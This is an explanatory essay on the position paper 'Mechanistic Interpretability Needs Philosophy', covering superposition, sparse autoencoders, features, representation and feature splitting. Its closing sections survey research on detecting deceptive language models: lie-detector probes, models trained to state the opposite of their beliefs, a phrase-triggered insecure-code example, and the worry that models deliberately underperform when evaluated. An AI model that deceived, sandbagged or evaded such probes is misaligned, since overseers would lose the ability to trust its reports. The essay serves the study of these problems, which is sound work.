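# The position paper "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy"

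## What the paper claims and what it means by a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal mechanisms that produce it. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody specifies what the finished network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers in this field need philosophy as "an ongoing partner" and not as an afterthought.

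The paper's nine authors were all at the University of Copenhagen when it first appeared. Six worked in the philosophy department, two in computer science, and Anders Søgaard in both. As a position paper, it argues for a view about where its field should go and need not report new experiments.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues by example, using three problems from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and elsewhere. The problems are how to divide a network into parts, what a network's "features" are, and how to detect deception from a network's internals. For each problem, the paper identifies questions that philosophers have already worked on and tries to show what that work adds.

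Examples can show that philosophy helps the field, but they cannot easily show that the field would fail without it. The word "needs" in the title is stronger than much of the text, where the authors promise "greater and more efficient progress". They do not hold that every result requires a philosopher. They also deny that philosophy has ready-made answers to the field's problems, and they describe the paper as an invitation to collaborate.

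Researchers in the field already admit to some confusion about their concepts. Sharkey and colleagues write that satisfying formal definitions of a feature are elusive, and that the goal of "understanding" a network deserves philosophical inquiry. They also remark that research can advance without firm foundations, because even confused concepts can be useful in practice. "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" agrees that the concepts are confused. If the two papers disagree, it is about how much this confusion hinders research.

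The first version of the paper, from June 2025, answered four objections. A May 2026 revision answered six and added practical recommendations. The November 2026 version added a case study on introspection (whether a model can report on its own internal states), a fuller account of behaviour, and more discussion of feature splitting, in which one item found by an interpretability tool splits into several narrower ones when the tool has more items to work with.

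### Looking inside a network

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the output. A neuron is one position in such a list. The state of a layer with two neurons is a point on a plane. With several thousand neurons, it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which researchers call activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for instance two parts of one to one part of another.

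Researchers have found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, although earlier work on image networks suggested that each neuron had one job, with single neurons that seemed to stand for *red* or *vertical edge*. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

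For example, a layer with only two neurons could register whether a text mentions cats, tax or rain. Two directions at right angles would not interfere with each other, but no third direction could be at right angles to both. The network can instead space three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−1/2, √3/2) for tax and (−1/2, −√3/2) for rain. Multiplying the layer's state by a property's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the reading for that property.

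A text about cats alone puts the layer at (1, 0). The readings are then 1 for cats and −1/2 for each of the others. If the network sets negative readings to zero, a standard operation, only cats remains. A text about cats and tax puts the layer at the sum of the two directions, (1/2, √3/2). The readings are then 1/2 for cats, 1/2 for tax and −1 for rain, so the right properties show up at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if the properties rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so they interfere much less than they do on a plane. But anyone who looked only at the first neuron would see it change with cats, tax and rain, and would struggle to say what it was for.

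Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on the activations of the network under study. It represents each activation pattern as a combination of a few items from a dictionary, which holds far more items than the layer has neurons, and then rebuilds the pattern from those items. It is trained to rebuild patterns accurately while using few items. Many of the items look meaningful to people, but the rebuilt patterns lose a good deal of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million items. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

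To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, labels a set of inputs for it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

Researchers test such a hypothesis by changing something inside the network and seeing how the output changes. In one common procedure, a researcher runs the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and saves the activations at some location, then runs "the capital of France is" and overwrites the activations at the same location with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that location carries something that makes the difference between the two answers. The test gives no information about what the prompts share, such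 as that the answer should be a city.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Researchers have used the word "mechanistic" inconsistently, sometimes for a method and sometimes for a particular community. Williams and colleagues propose using it as philosophers of science do. Kästner and Crook (2024) had already made the same connection in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*.

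That sense goes back largely to Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about mechanisms* (2000), which draws on examples from neurobiology and molecular biology and characterises mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". On this view, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have generally tried to capture how scientists use the word "mechanism" rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

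A toilet cistern is a mechanism in this sense. After each flush, the tank refills to the same level, and an observer could predict this without knowing why it happens. The mechanistic explanation is that the falling water lowers a float, the float's arm opens a valve, and the rising water lifts the float until the arm shuts the valve. The definition requires organisation because the same parts loose in a box would not control the water level.

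The explanation also covers cases that the observer has never seen. If you bend the arm down, the tank will stop filling sooner, and if you puncture the float so that it sinks, the water will not stop at all. Someone who knows which part acts on which also knows what to change to get a different result. Williams and colleagues count this support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, and it obviously appeals to people who want to control AI systems.

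Kästner and Crook's network example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated an image that strongly activates each neuron in the early layers, and sorted the neurons into families by what they appeared to detect. One family responded to curves. The team traced these neurons' connections back towards the input and found that neurons detecting striped or edge-like patterns in a small patch of the image feed neurons that detect rough lines. These feed detectors of lines and simple curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. The whole sequence involves about 50,000 parameters.

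To rule out the possibility that the neurons responded only to a limited set of curved objects, the team presented artificial curves and found that changing their fill and colour made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following the team's account of the original. The replacement's responses to the same images closely resembled those of the trained network. This is good evidence for the account, because a mistaken account of the wiring would be unlikely to yield working curve detectors.

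This evidence is about curves, however, which are easy to recognise and draw. Sharkey and colleagues complain of "streetlight interpretability". They say researchers have deliberately studied tasks that are simple to define, and that success on these tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

Not all philosophers of science accept the mechanistic framework. In a footnote to the earlier text, Williams and colleagues acknowledged critics who, for neuroscience and psychology, prefer explanations that cite causes and the effects of interventions without describing a mechanism. They wrote that this criticism may carry over to interpretability if brains and deep networks pose similar problems. They did not enter the debate, but observed that much of it depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism. The November 2026 text no longer cites these critics. The breadth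 of the definition still matters, because if it is broad enough, almost any causal account of a network would be mechanistic, and researchers would learn little from an answer to what makes their field "mechanistic".

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Interpretability researchers often contrast studying a network's internals with studying its inputs and outputs, because many different algorithms can solve the same task and a network's success does not reveal which one it uses. Williams and colleagues accept this point but still call the contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioural" approaches misleading.

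A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so researchers have to establish what that phenomenon is, and this is easy to get wrong. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its performance on a chosen task, and check it against average performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that performance varies widely between examples within a task. A circuit can therefore match the network's average performance without matching its performance on individual examples. The average alone is too coarse a description of what the circuit should explain.

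Behaviour also narrows down the candidate mechanisms. Several theorists of neuroscience have defended using behavioural data this way to study brains, and the philosophers Céline Budding and Carlos Zednik extended the argument to AI in 2024. Williams and colleagues have experiments in mind, rather than benchmark scores. They want researchers to map unexpected behaviour in edge cases, find where performance breaks down, and look for the "signatures" of specific algorithms.

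Addition on a twelve-hour clock face shows what a signature could be. One procedure starts at the first number and turns the hand forward by the second, so 4 and 6 give 10, and so do 2 and 8. Another finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the face and looks up the answer for that point. For 4 and 6, the halfway point lies towards the 5, and the answer is again 10. For 2 and 8, it lies at the exact centre of the dial, but so does the halfway point for 3 and 9, whose sum is 12, so the procedure must give both pairs the same answer. A network that used this second procedure would fail on opposite numbers, or at least be less confident about them if it had some other way to compensate. Its inputs and outputs alone would then be evidence for one algorithm over the other. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, describes two procedures much like these, and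 Williams and colleagues cite it for the point that one task admits several algorithms.

The argument also applies to work on model internals. William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, has urged researchers studying a mechanism to look "down, around and up", meaning at the parts, their surroundings, and the larger behaviour to which they contribute. On this view, nobody can work out a part's function by studying the part alone. Williams and colleagues think this holds especially for representations, which are internal states whose function is to carry information about something and so guide behaviour. An activation pattern that tracked the language of a text perfectly but never affected the output would not perform that function.

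The authors concede that much interpretability research already uses behaviour in this way, since researchers intervene by changing something inside a network and measuring its output. Sharkey and colleagues also say that validating a hypothesis about a network's parts means asking whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. The criticism therefore applies more to how the field describes itself than to its standard methods. The remaining recommendation is to study behaviour in more depth and connect it more closely with the work on internals. This is modest, but the trouble with task averages suggests that it has some substance.

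The case of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supports the recommendation. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook point out that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained it. The error raised a question that researchers answered by looking inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons made it possible to predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

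Sharkey and colleagues raise a limit of behavioural evidence that matters especially for safety. They worry that models may deliberately underperform when evaluated, which would make their behaviour misleading in a way that more careful testing of inputs and outputs may not expose. This explains why many researchers hope to learn more from models' internals, and it is consistent with the position of Williams and colleagues, who want both behavioural and internal evidence.

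## What a feature is and whether there is one right set of them

Researchers usually describe what happens inside a network in terms of "features", and Williams and colleagues think the word has two meanings that are easy to mix up. In 2024, Anthropic reported a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. "Feature" here could mean a direction in the model's activation space or the bridge itself. Philosophers call the direction the vehicle of the representation and the bridge its content. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

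Iwan Williams had made this point in a 2024 LessWrong post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, which quotes two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which means features must be inside the network, but they also mentioned "dog related features, including heads", and heads are parts of the dog. By "feature", Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) usually meant things like redness or a dog's snout, but sometimes meant directions in activation space.

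Readers can often tell which meaning a writer has in mind, so the distinction is probably most useful for separating research questions. Some questions are about content, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text, and whether it represents anything about its user. Others are about vehicles, such as when a network uses single neurons and when it uses directions that run across many neurons, which vehicle carries the language of the input, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. A researcher could show that a model represents the bridge without knowing where in the network it does so, or find an influential direction without knowing what it represents.

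In the only substantive reply to the post, a commenter doubted that people would stop using "feature" in both senses. The commenter thought it was harder to keep track of a different distinction, between features that researchers find from local statistics and those they find from their effect on the entire computation. This is a fair point about sparse autoencoders, which learn only from activations. An item in the dictionary might track bridges perfectly and still not be a vehicle, because the network does not use it.

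### What makes a state represent cats

Suppose an image classifier enters the same internal state whether it processes a picture of a cat or of a plush toy cat. If the state represents cats, it misrepresents the toy. But if it represents cat-shaped things, it is accurate, and any error arises later, when the network uses the shape to classify the toy as a cat. A theory of content should explain what makes one of these descriptions correct.

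A state doesn't represent something just because it correlates with it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, the state correlates with "dog, or horse in poor light". If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would represent that combination and could never misrepresent anything.

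Many philosophers reply that content depends on function. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is wrong because its job is to show how much fuel is left. For animals, theorists such as Ruth Millikan derive these functions from evolution. Neural networks did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea's theory also allows functions to come from learning and design.

This only partly suits trained networks. Language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks nobody trained them to do, so it is unclear which process fixes a state's function. Training also wouldn't settle the toy cat case if every cat-shaped thing in the training photographs was a cat, because the contents "cat" and "cat-shaped thing" would have served the network equally well.

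Other theories hold that one thing represents another by sharing its structure. A map, for example, represents a region because the distances between its marks correspond to the distances between towns. Joshua Engels and colleagues found a similar correspondence in the language model GPT-2, where activations for the names of weekdays form a cycle, as the days do. Søgaard and Williams have each explored theories of this kind for language models.

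But structure alone does not determine what each point represents. If you rotate the cycle by one place, it fits the week just as well, but Monday's point now stands for Tuesday. Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to the claim that large models are converging on a single picture of reality. The evidence for that claim is that different models' activations have similar structures, which does not establish what any of those activations represent.

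### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns widely held philosophical conditions on representation into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

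In Harding's main example, which is imaginary, the language model BERT has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb.

The researcher tests whether one layer's activations contain information about parts of speech by training a part-of-speech probe on them and checking that it works on new sentences.

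To test whether BERT uses information about parts of speech, the researcher takes a sentence that BERT judges correctly and alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the parts of speech. If BERT's judgement gets worse, it was using the information. The alteration has to affect every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the activations, because those layers might otherwise still get the information by a route the researcher missed. It also has to leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

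To test for misrepresentation, the researcher shifts the activations for "waltzes" towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, it had misrepresented the word, and this contributed to its error. If the probability does not rise, the researcher's explanation fails for that layer.

The requirement to leave other properties unchanged guards against false positives. In "The man with the children … at us", BERT correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". If it stops doing so after a researcher removes information about which nouns are singular, the prediction appears to be confirmed. But if the change also damaged information about the sentence's structure, BERT may have stopped because it could no longer match the verb to the right noun.

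Harding raises this problem for iterative null space projection, a method for removing a property from activations. The researcher trains a linear probe, erases whatever lies along the directions it reads, and repeats the process with new probes until linear probes stop working. The erased directions may also carry other information. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, cats had the direction (1, 0) and tax had (−1/2, √3/2). Erasing the cat direction sets the first neuron to zero. A text about tax alone then puts the layer at (0, √3/2), and its tax reading falls from 1 to 3/4. If the network then does worse on its task, the researcher cannot tell whether the cause was the loss of information about cats or about tax.

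Superposition implies that there are more properties than dimensions, which makes such overlaps inevitable. The method also makes side effects more likely, because it removes all the information a linear probe could find when the test requires only a reduction.

Williams and colleagues summarise Harding as arguing that the method fails to separate hypothesised content from confounding content. Harding concludes, more mildly, that there is no reason to think the method leaves other properties alone, but that it can still provide coarse evidence about use. Researchers can also probe for confounders they suspect, but not for ones they haven't thought of, and they may be unable to change one of two closely correlated properties without changing the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which property the network represents. The tests would therefore improve many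 experiments, but they may not settle whether the classifier represents cats or cat-shaped things.

### Concepts and whole propositions

Talk of features also obscures the difference between concepts and propositions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and someone with only a list of active concepts would not know which.

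Knowing which proposition a model represents is not enough either, because the model might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, in which systems would record a model's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states over time.

Williams and colleagues think this suggests a new research question about whether and how models build representations of propositions out of representations of concepts. This is one of their better examples, because a safety researcher who found representations of *kill* and *humans* in a model would very much want to know whether the model combines them into a proposition, and which one. The question is not entirely new to AI researchers, though. Chalmers notes that they already work on propositional interpretability under other names, but pay little attention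 to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

### Feature splitting

The items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary change with the dictionary's size, which the researcher chooses, although many researchers hoped that the method would provide a definitive list of a network's features. Trenton Bricken and colleagues, for example, had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might reveal the network's "true features". In 2023, they found an item that responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data mainly as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three items in its place: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

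Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They defined a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method was to move items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some items made the rebuilt activations less accurate because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. Others made them more accurate, which showed that the smaller dictionary lacked that information. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". This is a problem for checking a model's safety by reading through all its features,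 because nobody can tell from a dictionary what it leaves out.

Larger dictionaries had a different problem, which was that their items could be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 items of a large dictionary. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. These breakdowns were rough, accounting for only about 55% of the variation among the large dictionary's items. They were still meaningful enough that a language model, given descriptions of an item's parts, picked the right item from five options 73% of the time.

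The training method helps explain why compounds appear. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine items, one for each coloured shape, can describe it with one. Training favours using few items at a time, so it pushes a larger dictionary towards the nine compounds.

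The example assumes that the network has six true features and that the larger dictionary gets them wrong, so it is poor evidence that networks have no true features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend either looking for them by other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Many useful descriptions, or one algorithm

Williams and colleagues question what they call "the One True Decomposition". They object to phrases such as "ground truth network features" and to Sharkey and colleagues' Platonic metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints". Feature splitting may simply result from describing something at different levels of detail, but researchers who assume there is one correct division will treat it as a failure.

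Williams and colleagues draw their argument from the life sciences. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a basic activity, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, one nested inside the other, and neither description is more real. Which one matters depends largely on the researcher's aim. They expect the same to hold for neural networks, where one decomposition might be best for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that different explanatory aims can call for different, equally legitimate models of one system. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

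This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that base64 must "really" be one feature or three. But a realist can accept this and still hold that the network implements one algorithm. Clock addition, for example, can be done by turning the hand or by finding the midpoint. A network that uses the midpoint will do badly on opposite numbers whatever the researcher's purpose, so saying that it turns the hand would be false, not just less useful for some aims. The biological examples do not show that two conflicting accounts at the same level could both be right, because neurons and ion channels are different levels of a single mechanism.

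Realists also have a problem, because current tests may not be able to identify the algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it thoroughly.

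They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the two gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

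Pluralism does not account for this, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the explanatory aim and the method of simplification fixed so that the explanations would be rivals. A preference for simplicity still left more than one explanation. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, although networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

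These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. A realist could also argue that the tests are at fault. The circuit test, for instance, checks whether part of the network can perform the task alone, not whether the whole network performs it that way. This is plausible, but realists would still need a better test.

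The intervention test comes from causal abstraction, a framework for deciding when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Williams and colleagues cite it as an approach within the field that resembles pluralism, because it allows both high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network. To apply it, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's values. Most researchers use linear mappings, but the definition does not require them.

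Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the mapping between them is unrestricted. A powerful enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself, so a match would not be evidence that the network implements it. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem but assumes that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity in the mapping is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy.

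This matters for pluralism, which needs some way to reject bad decompositions. The standard Williams and colleagues propose rules out many of them, such as those that fail to predict what a network will do with new inputs. But they do not mention limits on mappings when they discuss pluralism, and without such limits, success under intervention is too easy to achieve.

Harding's test for use suggests one limit on decompositions. A probe counts only if the later layers could plausibly read the activations in the same way, so a decomposition that needs elaborate decoding would fail if those layers could not do it. Harding does not specify exactly which probes qualify. Even a strict limit might leave several candidates, since Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations per circuit when they treated each neuron as a single logic gate.

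Pluralists could accept that. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that evidence often leaves a class of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Researchers can then assert what these explanations have in common and reject all others. But what the later layers can read does not depend on anyone's explanatory aims, so a pluralist who adopts Harding's limit has to agree with the realist that some decompositions are wrong for every purpose.

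## Deception, belief and introspection as test cases

Many people hope to use interpretability to catch deceptive models. Detecting deception is the last open problem that Williams and colleagues discuss. It is a good test of their claim that mechanistic interpretability needs philosophy, because philosophers and AI researchers have already responded to each other's work on it.

### What lying and deception require

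On the standard philosophical view, you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to believe something false. You lie if you tell someone something false that you don't believe. Many deceptions are not lies. A footballer who feints to the left deceives without saying anything, and a seller can hide a car's rusty frame by talking only about its new tyres. A false statement may be a joke, a line in a play or an honest mistake rather than a deception.

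Deception therefore requires intentions, while lying requires beliefs and the ability to make statements. Some philosophers think lying also requires an intention to deceive. Whether language models have any of these is controversial. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its prompt. The code would look the same whether the model was pursuing a hidden goal or the phrase triggered the code like a reflex.

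Williams and colleagues consider a weaker definition, on which a model deceives if it persistently gives answers that users predictably misunderstand, whatever its internal states. They object that the plan to detect deception from a model's internals assumes that deception depends on internal states. Under the weaker definition, researchers would establish deception by studying outputs and users, and nothing inside the model could change their conclusion.

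This is right about the definition, but the internal search could still be useful. We define poisons by what they do to the body, and chemists still detect them by their composition. Researchers could likewise look for internal states that tend to produce misleading answers, and perhaps find them before anyone was misled. But they would have less reason to expect a single kind of state, because a model might mislead people out of ignorance in one case and deliberately in another.

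Researchers often label lies using proxies for belief and intention. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the experimenters told the model to deceive and it answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The instruction serves as the proxy for intention and the usual correct answer as the proxy for belief. This method is workable, but it covers only lies the model was told to tell.

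It also leaves out deception without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead without stating anything false. A detector that looks for statements the model represents as false may miss these cases.

### The search for beliefs

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran the statements through two language models and trained a probe on each model's activations to tell which were true. To check that the probe had not just learned about particular topics, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. They described this as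 extracting the model's "internal belief".

A model that reads a false statement written by someone else is not lying, despite the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Their explanations of why models produce falsehoods themselves also mostly describe mistakes. For example, a model that has already written "Pluto is the smallest" may struggle to finish the sentence truthfully.

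Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find a model's knowledge without telling the probe which statements were true. They paired each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", with both answers. Exactly one version of each pair is true, so they looked for a probe that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions, training minimises the average of

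(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The second term is there because a probe could satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5. The total is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

This method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions into the prompt to mislead the models. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not. The probe seemed to detect knowledge in the model even when the model's answers were wrong.

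In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell shared their code and datasets with the pair, who described themselves in a forum summary as "philosophers, not ML people".

Azaria and Mitchell's method again worked well on ordinary statements, with 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. But when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements, accuracy fell to 37–41%. They then trained new probes on the original scientific facts and on negated statements about companies. These probes still got only 53–60% of the negated facts right.

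Contrast-consistent search scored only 50–57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because researchers assign "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs in whichever way gives the higher score. Many of the probes had only learned to detect negation. In one layer, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without "not" and 0.012 for sentences with it. Such a probe satisfies the training formula almost perfectly without carrying any information about truth.

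Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and adjusted the activations to remove the difference between the two versions of each question. Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment, but it did not work on their sentences, though they accept that a better one probably exists. They also used short factual sentences, whereas Burns and colleagues had used longer material such as film reviews, so the result does not refute the original figures.

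Their conceptual arguments are harder to answer with better engineering. Researchers have to train probes on statements they can confidently label true or false, and most of the true ones will also be commonly believed. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore score just as well. The consistency requirement does not rule out such a probe, because every statement either is both true and commonly believed or is not, and the probabilities of those two cases also add up to 1.

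A probe's output might also be accurate without being what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he neither believes them nor invests according to them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Harding's condition that the system must use the state. They consider whether language models have beliefs a largely empirical question, because keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text.

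### Whether the critique changed the experiments

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple statements in Meta's Llama 2 models. They said they were following Levinstein and Herrmann in adding negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or". They also tried to separate truth from plausible wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false.

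In the larger models, probes trained on statements comparing two numbers could classify statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also suggested that earlier probes may have failed on negations because they picked up a signal for close association, such as between Beijing and China. This signal would correlate with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China". That would explain why accuracy in the earlier replication fell below 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

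They then tested whether the models used the directions the probes had found. They asked a model to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and shifted its activations along a probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or labelled true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

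One way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found this way from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions found from the same data by logistic regression, a common method of training probes, scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the probes were about as accurate. Evidently, the model can use the directions found by two probes to very different degrees even when the probes are equally good at recognising truth.

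A control experiment makes these results less conclusive. Marks and Tegmark found another direction using text that was likely or unlikely rather than true or false, and shifting activations along it scored 0.70 and 0.54. Yet probes trained on this text were poor at recognising truth. The effect may have occurred because likely statements about Spanish vocabulary were usually also true. Even so, a large effect on the answers does not establish that a direction represents truth. The model was also only labelling statements on request, which is a narrow use of a belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed", and cite Levinstein and Herrmann on this problem.

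The 2025 version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* described this study as "partly in response" to the philosophers' concerns; in later versions the wording is "directly informed". The stronger wording is fair for the negated and compound statements but not for the interventions, for which Marks and Tegmark cite earlier interpretability studies rather than Levinstein and Herrmann.

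An experiment on negation was the part of Levinstein and Herrmann's critique that changed the datasets. A machine learning researcher could also have thought of it, since Burns and colleagues had already built their method around negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann had a philosophical reason for starting with negation, because formal theories of belief assume that anyone with a degree of confidence in a claim also has one in its negation. Marks and Tegmark did not solve Levinstein and Herrmann's more distinctively philosophical worry, which was about common belief.

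Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A belief-like representation should usually be accurate, cohere with the system's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the system does. No criterion is enough alone. For example, many internal structures could be roughly coherent without having anything to do with belief. The criteria can be met to different degrees, so researchers can ask how belief-like a representation is without settling whether it is a belief.

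### How well lie detectors work now

Recent probes can detect deception well when researchers have a clear idea of the kind they are looking for. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on a Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, but they still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

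*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors. One read the model's written reasoning, one used the probabilities the model gave to words, and two were activation probes. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when prompts led the models to lie.

Cooney also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed. To verify the hidden beliefs, Cooney checked the models' written reasoning and whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Most earlier models trained for such tests did not meet this standard, according to the forum summary of *Did you lie?*. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on the 13 models. The detector that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the verification gave it an advantage by favouring beliefs that were readable in the reasoning.

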